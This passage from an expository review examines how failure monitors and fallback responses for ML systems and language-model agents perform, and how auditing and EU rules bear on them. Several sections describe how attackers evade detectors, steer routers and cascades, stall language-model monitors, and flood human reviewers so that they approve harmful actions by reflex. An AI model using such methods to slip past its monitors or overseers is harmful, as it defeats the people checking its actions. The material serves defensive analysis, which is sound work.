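The researchers compared 15 combinations of monitor and test set on five usual measures of how well and how early a monitor detects failures. Of the 75 resulting verdicts, 61 favoured the monitors. On whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening, none of the 15 verdicts was favourable. Many of the verdicts share data, so they are weaker evidence than 75 independent tests.

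One reason for the high detection scores is that failed runs always lasted 220 steps. Counting a run's steps separated failures from successes perfectly, but only when it was too late to help. When the researchers limited the lack-of-movement monitor to an early part of each run, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

False-alarm rates also rose between tuning and testing. The researchers set each monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but one type of monitor that read the model's internal activations averaged 26.5% on new data. When they chose thresholds to minimise cost instead, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test.

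Changing the response helped more. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost of the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but in the two main settings it still wasn't clearly cheaper than never intervening. On the weakened models, one monitor did reduce costs in three of six tests. The largest saving came where 34% of runs failed, as the formula predicts, because a higher failure rate leaves fewer successful runs to interrupt.

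All of these tests ran in simulation with one simple recovery script. On a real robot, a better recovery method could make the same alarms worthwhile, and contact with objects could make both failures and resets more expensive.

### Interventions that rescue and disrupt

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have a similar problem. An intervention may rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the change in the success rate as

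*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *p* is the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it disrupts. Intervention raises the success rate only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

A monitor trained to predict failures did so very accurately, scoring 0.94 on the same scale. After an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its instructions. On questions that required combining several facts, undoing the last action lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. Nearly all the disruption on these questions came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

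The result was better on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents usually failed. In a 50-task pilot, one agent failed about 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of failures but disrupted 56% of successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.7 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before deployment, but with only about five successes per round, it gives only a rough estimate of the disruption rate.

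Better prediction alone would not have helped much. On the factual questions, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, though no real system can always tell which result is better.

What a new attempt keeps from the old one can matter more than the alarm. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped programming agents that seemed likely to fail and restarted them. Out of every 100 runs by one agent, their monitor stopped about 39, roughly 16 of which would have succeeded.

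| New attempt | Rescued, per 100 tasks | Lost, per 100 tasks | Success rate | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restart | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| From scratch | about 4.6 | about 4.4 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| With access to the earlier code changes | about 6.6 | about 1.4 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Access to the earlier changes mainly protected the runs that had been going well. With that access, each additional solved task took as much computing as about 8 normal runs, compared with about 90 when the agent restarted from scratch.

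Corrections from another model can also hurt a capable agent. In the same study, written feedback from Claude Sonnet 4 raised a weaker agent's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the stronger agent's from 66.6% to 63.4%. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found that written advice had no consistent effect on success in programming tasks, although it sometimes reduced computing costs.

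Temporary control by a poor substitute has similar effects on drones. In the simulations of *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), holding the heading for 20 steps caused about 23% of otherwise successful missions to fail. The danger of this seemingly cautious response depends on what is ahead of the drone.

### Predicting whether a response will help

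A monitor that estimates only the risk of failure doesn't estimate how well the alternatives to continuing would work. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and tried continuing, handing the task to an expert and quitting. When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, so the high risk alone could not be used to tell which tasks the expert could still save.

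The researchers then trained controllers on the results of the different responses. In a test with 300 new tasks, the stronger model GPT-5.4 took over whenever a controller requested help:

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Predicted benefit of each response | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The controller that predicted benefits was better on both counts. But it scored only 0.03 points per task more than quitting every task immediately, under the weights Zhang and colleagues chose, which penalize a failed task as much as they reward a completed one. The improvement was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the available response was to have the model check its own answer.

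Sometimes the best response to an error is to wait. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. For example, an agent that types a city into the wrong field may notice and start again. An agent that corrects one error may still fail the task, however, and waiting is unsafe if the error is an irreversible payment.

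A cautious rule can give extra weight to disruption. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (a different group from the one behind SelfChecker), studied agents that sometimes received outdated or missing information about their surroundings. The system could respond by requesting a new observation. If *p*₀ is the predicted chance of success without this and *p*₁ the chance with it, their rule scores the request as

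(1 − *p*₀)*p*₁ − λ*p*₀(1 − *p*₁).

With λ = 1, this is *p*₁ − *p*₀, the predicted gain. A larger λ makes the system less likely to interrupt a run that is probably going well. Across 300 test runs, selective requests raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, which is nine more successful runs, and the system never interrupted an agent whose information was correct. Seven of those nine successes came from the 75 runs with the most outdated information, so the benefit may be small where such faults are rare.

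### Rare errors and chosen costs

The response with the lowest average cost can still be dangerous. Suppose a backup controller costs 1 after every alarm because it drives slowly. Keeping the learned controller costs nothing after 9,999 of 10,000 alarms, but after the remaining one it causes a crash that costs 5,000. Its average cost is 0.5, so the cost rule would choose it. A test with 1,000 alarms would have about a 90% chance of containing no crash, and the learned controller would then appear to cost nothing.

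In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that average performance is a poor guide when rare failures cause most of the harm. They recommend firm limits on what an autonomous system may do and tests under the worst plausible conditions. One way to combine this with the cost rule is to exclude every response whose risk of catastrophe is above a fixed limit, then choose the one with the lowest cost from the rest. Showing that a response meets the limit may require far more evidence than an ordinary test provides.

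The result also depends on whether the calculation includes harm to others. A robotaxi company pays its remote staff, but other road users bear much of the harm from a crash or a blocked ambulance. If the company counts only its own costs, it may ask for human review too rarely, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

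## Attacks on alarms and on what follows them

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental and occur at rates an operator can measure in advance. Those rates no longer apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. A monitor that flags 60% of accidental errors may flag none of the errors an attacker causes.

Suppose someone alters a road sign that shows a speed limit of 30. The attacker may want to avoid an alarm, so that the classifier outputs 80 and the car accepts it. If the system substitutes an alternative prediction after an alarm, the attacker may instead want to raise one, as long as the alternative is 80. The attacker may also want to cause so many alarms that remote staff cannot answer them or the cars stop in the road. A power cut in San Francisco did this to Waymo's cars, and an attacker could try to do it on purpose.

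### Avoiding the alarm

Substitution and human review begin only after an alarm, so protection depends entirely on the monitor. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial images. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector was present. Attackers who knew exactly how the detector worked got past all ten. Against these attackers, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

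One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who took the detector into account succeeded every time, with altered digits only about 10% further from the originals than the unaware attacker's.

Later evaluations have found similar weaknesses. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied AI agents that decide when machines need maintenance. An attacker who knew the defences defeated a standard statistical detector on 50.4% of the sensor data. The paper also cites Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight published defences against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than half the time against all eight.

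ConfGuard, a monitor, relies on the fact that a worn engine does not repair itself. It compares each prediction of an engine's remaining life with the earlier predictions it accepted. In its developers' tests on NASA turbofan data, it caught two simpler attacks on every engine before they did any harm. But it missed every attack by an idealised attacker who knew the monitor's limits and stayed just inside them at every step. That attacker could cause needless maintenance at 64% of the points tested on healthy engines, compared with 14% for the simpler attacks.

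### What a robust alarm would imply

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that resists every attack up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that resists every attack up to half that size. Many researchers had assumed that detecting an altered image was easier than labelling it correctly.

A detector here means a model together with its monitor, which either labels or rejects each input. Let *x* be an unaltered image and ε a distance, measured for example by the largest change to any pixel. The detector is *robust* on *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered image within ε of *x*.

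Tramèr builds the classifier from this detector. Given a possibly altered image *x̂*, it follows these steps:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, search all images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved the original image *x* by at most ε/2 to produce *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, its label is correct, because *x̂* is within ε of *x*. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the search will always find an image it accepts, because *x* is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts *x*.

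The search may find a different image *x*′ first, but that image also has the correct label. Its distance from the original is at most

*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x*′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and every image that the detector accepts within ε of *x* gets the correct label. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

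The search is too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, it has nine possible values, so there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. The detector is usually a neural network, and no practical method is certain to find an accepted image without checking them all.

In principle, then, a robust alarm can be used to find a correct alternative prediction, at least for small attacks. For attacks between ε/2 and ε in size, the search may find a wrong label even if the alarm works. The proof doesn't cover ordinary errors, because it assumes that the detector labels the unaltered image correctly.

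Tramèr used the result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. One detector for CIFAR-10 missed 19% of attacks and rejected 20% of normal images, and its model mislabelled 5% of normal images. Even if these failures never overlapped, the detector would be robust on 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of images. This would imply a classifier robust on 56% of images at half the distance, when the best classifier known at the time reached 10%.

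For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The claims could still be true, because the implied classifier needs an impossible amount of computing. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing. It is more likely that the claims were wrong, since most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

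Results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee are much closer to what the proof predicts. One such detector was provably robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best comparable classifier was provably robust on 39% against perturbations half as large.

### The security test of SelfChecker++

Xiao and colleagues write that repairing flagged images makes a model "immune to adversarial attacks". They tested this with altered images from four tools. FGSM and PGD look for small changes that alter a model's output, while ADAPT and RobOT generate test cases that expose a model's weaknesses.

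All four tools attack only the model, so none of the tests targeted the alarm, or the alarm and the repair together. The tests therefore match the easiest case in Carlini and Wagner's study, where the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Even in this case, SelfChecker++ flagged only about 70% of the wrong outputs on average.

The repair closely follows an earlier defence called Defense-GAN, which also replaces an image with the closest one that a generator can produce. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed an attack on Defense-GAN that took the repair into account and succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits. They also found images that the generator can produce but the classifier mislabels, which even a perfect repair would leave unchanged.

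Simpler repairs have done no better. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods, two of which blurred the input or added random changes to it. Tramèr lists removing noise and compressing images among the approaches known to be ineffective.

SelfChecker++ combines its repair with an alarm, but an attacker has to defeat only one of them. An attack succeeds if the image avoids the alarm, because the repair is then never applied, or if the image still causes a wrong prediction after the repair. The test results support the claim that SelfChecker++ often corrects the effects of attacks that were not designed against it, but they do not show that it is immune to attack.

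The search in Tramèr's proof accepts only a nearby image that passes the detector. SelfChecker++ instead takes the closest image from its generator, however far away it is, and does not run the alarm again on that image.

### Steering what follows the alarm

Human review has an advantage against altered images because attackers usually keep the changes too small for a person to notice. A reviewer who looks at the altered 30 sign still sees a 30. The advantage shrinks if the system also shows the reviewer the model's wrong answer, which may influence their judgment.

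Replacing the model's prediction with an alternative is safe only if the attacker cannot influence the source of the alternative. SelfChecker takes its alternative from the same layers that process the altered image, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its vote unstable under attack.

Arunkumar and colleagues' tests show benefits and drawbacks of automatic correction. Their system predicts a machine's remaining life from sensor data, and a fixed rule turns the prediction into a maintenance decision. If an agent's decision differs from the rule's, the system tells the agent what the rule requires and lets it try once more. The case goes to a person only if the agent's second decision also differs from the rule's.

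This worked well against false instructions in documents the agent read, because the rule does not use those documents. The system's score for useful decisions rose to 0.92, from 0.48 with a defensive prompt alone.

Automatic correction worked badly when the attacker altered the sensor data to make a failing machine look healthy. The agent often suggested an inspection, which was the better decision, but the rule called for no action and the correction overruled the agent. Decisions cost an average of $840, compared with $205 when the disagreement went straight to a person.

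An attacker can also influence who reviews a case. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that chose between a model and three simulated experts for each CIFAR-100 image. The attack changed only this choice, not the experts' answers. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2% when the attack sent images to the wrong decision-maker, and to 13.4% when it sent them to the weakest expert. One possible motive is money, since an expert paid per case would earn more by receiving more cases.

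The researchers then trained the system to resist such attacks:

| Method | No attack | Sent to the wrong decision-maker | Sent to the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Robust training | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

Robust training lowers accuracy by 5.8 points on normal images and raises it by 32.6 points against the first attack, so overall accuracy improves if more than about 15% of the images are attacks of that kind. For attacks that favour the weakest expert, the threshold is about 10%. An operator cannot rely on past data to estimate how common either attack will be, because the attacker decides how often to attack.

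Similar attacks work on systems that choose between language models. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades, in which a small model passes doubtful cases to a larger one. Their attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6% in some tests and raised the cost of processing text by up to 148.9% in others. An attacker can suppress the alarm to keep a hard question with the small model, or trigger it so that the system wastes money on the larger one.

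*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied routers, which choose a model before any model has answered. An attack made one router send simple questions to the expensive model in nearly every test. The researchers' filter detected more than 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal questions. The detection rate may not hold for new attacks designed to avoid the filter, as Carlini and Wagner's results illustrate.

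### Forcing alarms

An attacker who cannot produce a particular wrong answer may still be able to cause alarms. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests, an attack on the sensor data made the system send 96.1% of its decisions to human reviewers, compared with 8% in normal operation. The average cost per decision rose from $6.90 to $43, nearly all of it for reviewers' time. The published figures imply about $45 per review.

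The system carried out no wrong decisions during this attack, but it did no useful work either. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that such an attack is easy to notice. A smaller attack may be harder to notice. If an attacker raised the share of reviewed decisions from 8% to 12%, reviewers would have 50% more work, and the operator might blame the weather or an ageing machine.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers may start approving requests by reflex long before a missed error reveals the problem. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. An attacker could therefore flood reviewers with harmless alarms to make them more likely to approve a harmful action.

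An attacker could also exploit a system that defers less when its queue is long, as under the rule of Saketos and colleagues. Filling the queue would make the system keep many wrong answers that it would otherwise have sent to an expert.

Automatic substitution avoids reviewer fatigue, but forced alarms can harm its outputs more directly. With SelfChecker, every alarm that an attacker forces on a correct output produces an error. With human review, the same false alarm takes up the reviewer's time, but the output stays correct if the reviewer confirms it. SelfChecker++ does not always introduce an error, but its repairs are slow, so many alarms at once could overload the computers it runs on.

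Several attacks use safety measures to deny service. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that makes a safeguard misclassify ordinary requests as dangerous, so legitimate users get no answer. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), an attacker plants a document among those a language model looks up before answering, which makes the model refuse chosen questions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that an attacker can also stall a language-model monitor, and that a time limit only forces a choice between letting unchecked actions through and blocking legitimate ones.

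### Limiting the load on reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource that routine alarms use up. It finds that a system is safest when fewer than all of its actions are sent for review, and that a monitor that accounts for the reviewer's load also resists a flooding attack.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when many people can submit material with little effort and the number of reviewers grows slowly. It looks for ways to limit the load without judging the content. This avoids adding a content filter, which would be one more classifier that an attacker could try to fool.

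The simplest such measure is a limit on how many alarms one source can send to reviewers. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a day, ordinary users cause 60 alarms, and an attacker adds 400. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they reach only about 13 of the 60 from ordinary users. With a limit of 20 alarms per account, an attacker with one account adds only 20, and the reviewers can handle all 80 alarms. But an attacker with 20 accounts can still add 400.

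Separate queues help in that case. If the operator reserves 70 of the 100 daily reviews for established customers, new accounts cannot use up those reviews. Honest new users still share the remaining 30 reviews with the attacker, and the protection fails if the attacker takes over established accounts.

Any limit also needs a rule for alarms that exceed it. If the system accepts the outputs behind those alarms without checking them, the attacker can get a harmful one through. If it blocks them, the attacker can shut out anyone who shares the limit. A safe default action avoids both problems, where one exists that has little downside.

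Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting the number of reviews per machine and watching for a sudden rise in reviews across the fleet. The normal rate is known from testing, so a rate far above it is evidence of an attack. They have not tested either measure.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that, during a flood of cases, an AI agent should be allowed to do less or a second person's approval should be required. Restricting the agent reduces the number of new cases, although that may be what the attacker wants. A second approval makes a careless decision less likely but doubles the work per case, so the 100 reviews in the example would cover only 50 cases. It suits a few dangerous actions better than the whole queue.

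*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses people who change their inputs to get a favourable decision from a classifier, as a loan applicant might, rather than to disrupt a service. An operator who anticipates these changes and chooses the best rule for when to withhold a decision is never worse off for having that option, whatever it costs to use, because the operator can always choose never to withhold one. This guarantee depends on predicting how people will respond, so a rule designed for loan applicants may fail against someone who only wants to fill the review queue.

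## Keeping a check on automated fallback

Even without an attacker, an automated fallback can go wrong for months before anyone notices. A person reviewing alarms may point out that the same strange case keeps recurring, but software that substitutes a wrong label keeps doing so while its records look normal. Operators therefore have to check the automated responses, even though they introduced them to save people's time.

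### Wrong substitutions that nobody sees

When a person reviews an alarm, the operator gets an answer to compare with the model's output and the alternative prediction. When the system substitutes the alternative without review, nobody learns whether it was right. Complaints reveal only some of the errors, since a loan applicant may object to being wrongly rejected but probably won't object to being wrongly accepted.

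To check automated fallback, the system sends people an *audit sample*, a random share of its substitutions, and they decide each case without seeing the alternative. A small sample is enough to reveal a bad fallback. For example, SelfChecker's alternative was wrong after 362 of the 493 alarms on CIFAR-10, so ten random cases would contain about seven wrong labels.

A sample without errors is harder to interpret. If the fallback is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is

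(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the automated fallback has an error rate of 1%, the probability of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An operator who reviews 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when a review of *n* cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / *n*.

A limit of 1% may be good enough for photo labels, but it is almost no use for judging the risk of rare disasters. To show that a fallback causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million uses, the operator would need to review about 3 million uses and find no disasters. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco might happen at most once in 10 million miles, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 30 million miles of driving without such a crash.

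The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only a share *r* of them, the limit rises to 3 / (*rn*). With 300 cases and reviewers who spot 60% of errors, the limit is 1.7% rather than 1%. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A sample of road signs from July is weak evidence about January, and the count of cases has to start again from zero when the model is updated.

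### Why reviewing only the alarms misleads

Many operators will already have people looking at some alarms, and may think that this makes an audit unnecessary. But the alarmed cases are not typical. The VGG-16 results on CIFAR-10 show how far they can differ from the rest:

| Images | Number | Wrong outputs from the model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an alarm | 493 | 386 | 78% |
| Without an alarm | 9,507 | 397 | 4.2% |
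| All | 10,000 | 783 | 7.8% |

An operator who reviews only the alarms finds 386 errors in 10,000 images and may conclude that the model is 96.1% accurate, when the true figure is 92.2%. The monitor missed half of the errors but appears to the operator to have missed none. If the monitor got worse and caught only a quarter of the errors, the operator would find about 196 and might think that the model had improved.

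The audit therefore has to include cases that raised no alarm. Suppose people review all 493 alarms and a random 300 of the other 9,507 images. Each of those 300 stands for about 32 images, so an error among them has to count about 32 times. If *eᵢ* is 1 when the output in reviewed case *i* is wrong and 0 when it is right, π*ᵢ* is the chance that the system would select that case, and *N* is the total number of cases, the estimated error rate is

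(1 / *N*) Σᵢ *eᵢ* / π*ᵢ*.

The 300 images would contain 12 or 13 errors on average, which represent about 397, and the estimate would match the true 7.8%. The estimate is rough, but without the sample the operator would have none. From a typical sample of this size, the operator could conclude only that the monitor catches somewhere between 39% and 68% of the errors.

Developers also need correct labels to improve the system, and they do not get one when an alternative prediction is substituted without human review. They may be tempted to save the alternative predictions as correct labels instead. On CIFAR-10, about 73% of the labels saved after an alarm would be wrong, and a model trained on them would learn SelfChecker's mistakes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the general problem as a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence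 the data it later receives.

A system with a fallback should store the input as it was at the time, the original output, the alternative, the software version and the source of every label, so that its decisions can be reconstructed later. Ghosh and colleagues describe a deployment of HeartSteps, an app that decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity, in which recent step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision and the algorithm used estimates instead. The system did not log these estimates, and the real counts later filled the gaps, so researchers could no longer tell why the algorithm had made those decisions.

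### When an emergency measure becomes routine

A fallback that works well hides the fault that triggered it. In the Oralytics toothbrushing trial, the backup was the last schedule stored on each participant's app, which covered 70 days. After a crash of the main algorithm, participants would have kept receiving messages for weeks, with nothing on their phones to suggest a problem.

The staff found out because the system emailed them. Trella and colleagues recommend sorting faults into three levels. A red fault harms participants or ruins the data and needs immediate attention. A yellow fault only stops the algorithm from learning or personalising its decisions, and a green one only needs to be recorded. A fallback often turns a red fault into a yellow one, which gives engineers more time to repair it but also a reason to put the repair off.

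The log in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* lists seven faults that triggered a fallback. Adding up the participants affected on each day gives 109 participant-days out of about 5,500, or 2%. Two outages of two days each account for 94 of them. The longest fault lasted six days, but the algorithm failed to obtain app data for only one person. Trella and colleagues traced this fault to the growing number of participants, whose requests had exceeded a limit in another part of the system. Such faults tend to get worse as a service grows.

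In MiWaves, a similar trial for young adults who use cannabis, the team knowingly let a fallback become routine. When participants changed time zones and missed a daily report, the algorithm received no usable data and left those decisions out of its learning. This affected fewer than 3% of decisions, so the team didn't fix it immediately. That was probably reasonable in a 30-day trial, but in a permanent service the algorithm would keep learning less from people who travel.

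Some faults trigger no fallback. Oralytics staff noticed that only a few participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but another program had sent blank schedules to some of the apps because it had not waited for all of the algorithm's schedules. In MiWaves, the team removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, which then assigned some people the decisions meant for others. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) therefore recommends that such trials monitor both whether the software ran and whether its decisions follow the intended probabilities. In that trial, the first kind of monitoring caught within days a data-collection fault that the researchers would otherwise have discovered only after the trial.

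### Limits on what a fallback may do

Operators can also limit how long a fallback may run, how often it may act and what it may decide. For example, one insulin pump gives a fixed dose for at most 90 minutes, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row.

Dai and colleagues propose a stricter condition for giving a system more authority. Each safety property, such as the ability to recover from a fault, should have a signal that the operator can measure, an action fixed in advance and a named person who takes over. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test this rule, but it addresses an obvious weakness of limits, which are useless if nobody has decided what happens when the system reaches them.

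A limit on the number of substitutions can also detect a cause shared by many alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases an hour and normally substitutes 20 outputs. If the alarms are independent, 35 or more will occur by chance in about one hour in 670, so a rule that stops substitution at 35 would cause a needless stop about once every four weeks. If a camera fault doubled the number of alarms to 40 an hour, the rule would probably stop substitution within the first hour or two.

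The rule works less well if the alarms are not independent. One snowstorm can blur thousands of road signs without any fault in the system, and the rule then withdraws the fallback from every car just when most of them need it. If the cars wait for remote staff after the stop, the rule could create a queue like the one in the San Francisco blackout. An attacker who can force alarms could also trigger the stop on purpose. Errors that raise no alarm do not count towards the limit.

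Limits on scope let the system substitute only where an error would do little harm. In a program that labels photographs of skin, for example, the system might substitute one harmless condition for another but send every possible cancer to a doctor. The difficulty is that the system has to judge the stakes from labels that may be wrong. Suppose that in 900 alarmed photographs the output and the alternative are both harmless conditions, but 9 of the photographs actually show a melanoma. The rule lets all 9 through. (Cruise's software made an error of this kind when it classified the crash as a side collision.)

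A random audit of 300 of those 900 photographs would have about a 97% chance of including at least one melanoma, which would show the operator that the rule is unsafe. On average it would include 3 of the 9 melanomas, and the other 6 patients would still have the wrong label. Because a random audit measures the error rate but corrects only the cases in the sample, the operator then has to review the other 600 photographs.

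### Acting at once and reviewing soon after

A system can sometimes act immediately and still have a person check the action within an hour or a day. Oralytics and MiWaves handled technical faults this way. The fallback ran at once, and staff received an alert and fixed most faults within a day or two.

How much the later review is worth depends on how much harm it can still undo. Let *s* be the probability that the alternative prediction is right, *E* the cost of an error, *R* the cost of a review and *u* the share of the harm that a prompt review can reverse. If the reviewer is always right, reviewing a substitution afterwards pays when

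*R* < *u*(1 − *s*)*E*.

For SelfChecker on CIFAR-10, *s* is about 27%. If a wrong label costs $10 and a review can reverse all of the harm, the operator can pay up to about $7.30 per review. If other programs have already used the wrong label and only half of the harm is reversible, the limit falls to about $3.70. If none of the harm is reversible, the review doesn't help that case, but the label it provides may prevent the next error.

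Designers can sometimes make an action easier to undo. A program can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour instead of sending or cancelling it. But the hold may delay someone's wages, and the recycle bin keeps even files that the user wanted to destroy. The reviewer may also hesitate to reverse what the system has already done, much as people tend to keep the first answer they see.

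The design fails when an action cannot be undone, such as giving a drug dose or causing a collision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, points out that some physical harm is permanent, and that human intervention gives little protection if operators learn of a problem too late or lack the information, time or authority to act. For such actions, a person has to decide before the system acts, or engineers have to test the automatic response so thoroughly that it doesn't need a review, which takes more than an audit of a few hundred cases.

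### What developers reported

There is little evidence on how often real systems use each of these responses. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers how their autonomous components dealt with errors and violations of requirements, and 34 people answered this question.

| Response to a violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a human operator | 30% |
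| Hand over control to the operator | 20% |
| Act autonomously | 16% |
| Respond autonomously and adapt the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the operator | 3% |

About half of the answers involve telling or asking a person, and about a third leave the response to the machine. Developers could choose several answers, and the figures add up to roughly 100%, so they are probably shares of all answers rather than of developers. A developer who notifies an operator may also let the machine act.

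The researchers also collected the survey's answers between April and June 2019, earlier than its publication date suggests, and only 12% of the components used machine learning. Across the whole survey, 40% of respondents worked in the space industry, where a signal may take minutes or hours to reach the machine. The figures are therefore weak evidence about today's robotaxis or language models. They also don't show whether the operators who received a notification looked at it in time.

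### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on these questions, but most of them do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

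| High-risk systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | Medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The examples come from the National Law Review (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and bring them to a safe stop. The people in charge must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to review each alarm, so a system with automated fallback can comply. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately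 confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 15* lists "backup or fail-safe plans" among the things that technical solutions for robustness "may include", so a fallback is not mandatory. It does require developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Saving unchecked alternative predictions as training labels would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The requirement may not apply to a model that its developers retrain only between releases, although the same errors can build up there.

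Neither article sets a sample size for audits or a maximum duration for a fallback. Technical standards could specify these, and companies that follow the EU's official standards can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of these official standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

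The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording of the article.)

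A lender that automatically replaces a doubtful credit decision with another one is still making an automated decision, so the same conditions apply. The right to contest the decision works like a review after the fact, but people can use it only if they know about the decision and object to it, so most reviewed cases will be refusals. The lender still needs a random audit to find the loans it wrongly approved.

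Cars fall mostly under vehicle approval law rather than the AI Act, and Articles 14 and 15 of the Act do not apply to them directly. UN Regulation No. 157, which sets the ten-second takeover period for motorway driving, also requires the car to record when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins to stop by itself. These records show how often the fallback runs, but not whether each stop was necessary. For medical devices, existing EU law requires manufacturers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a device's lifetime, even if the AI Act's dates change. An audit sample is one way to obtain such data for a device that substitutes its own predictions.

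### Oversight that exists only on paper

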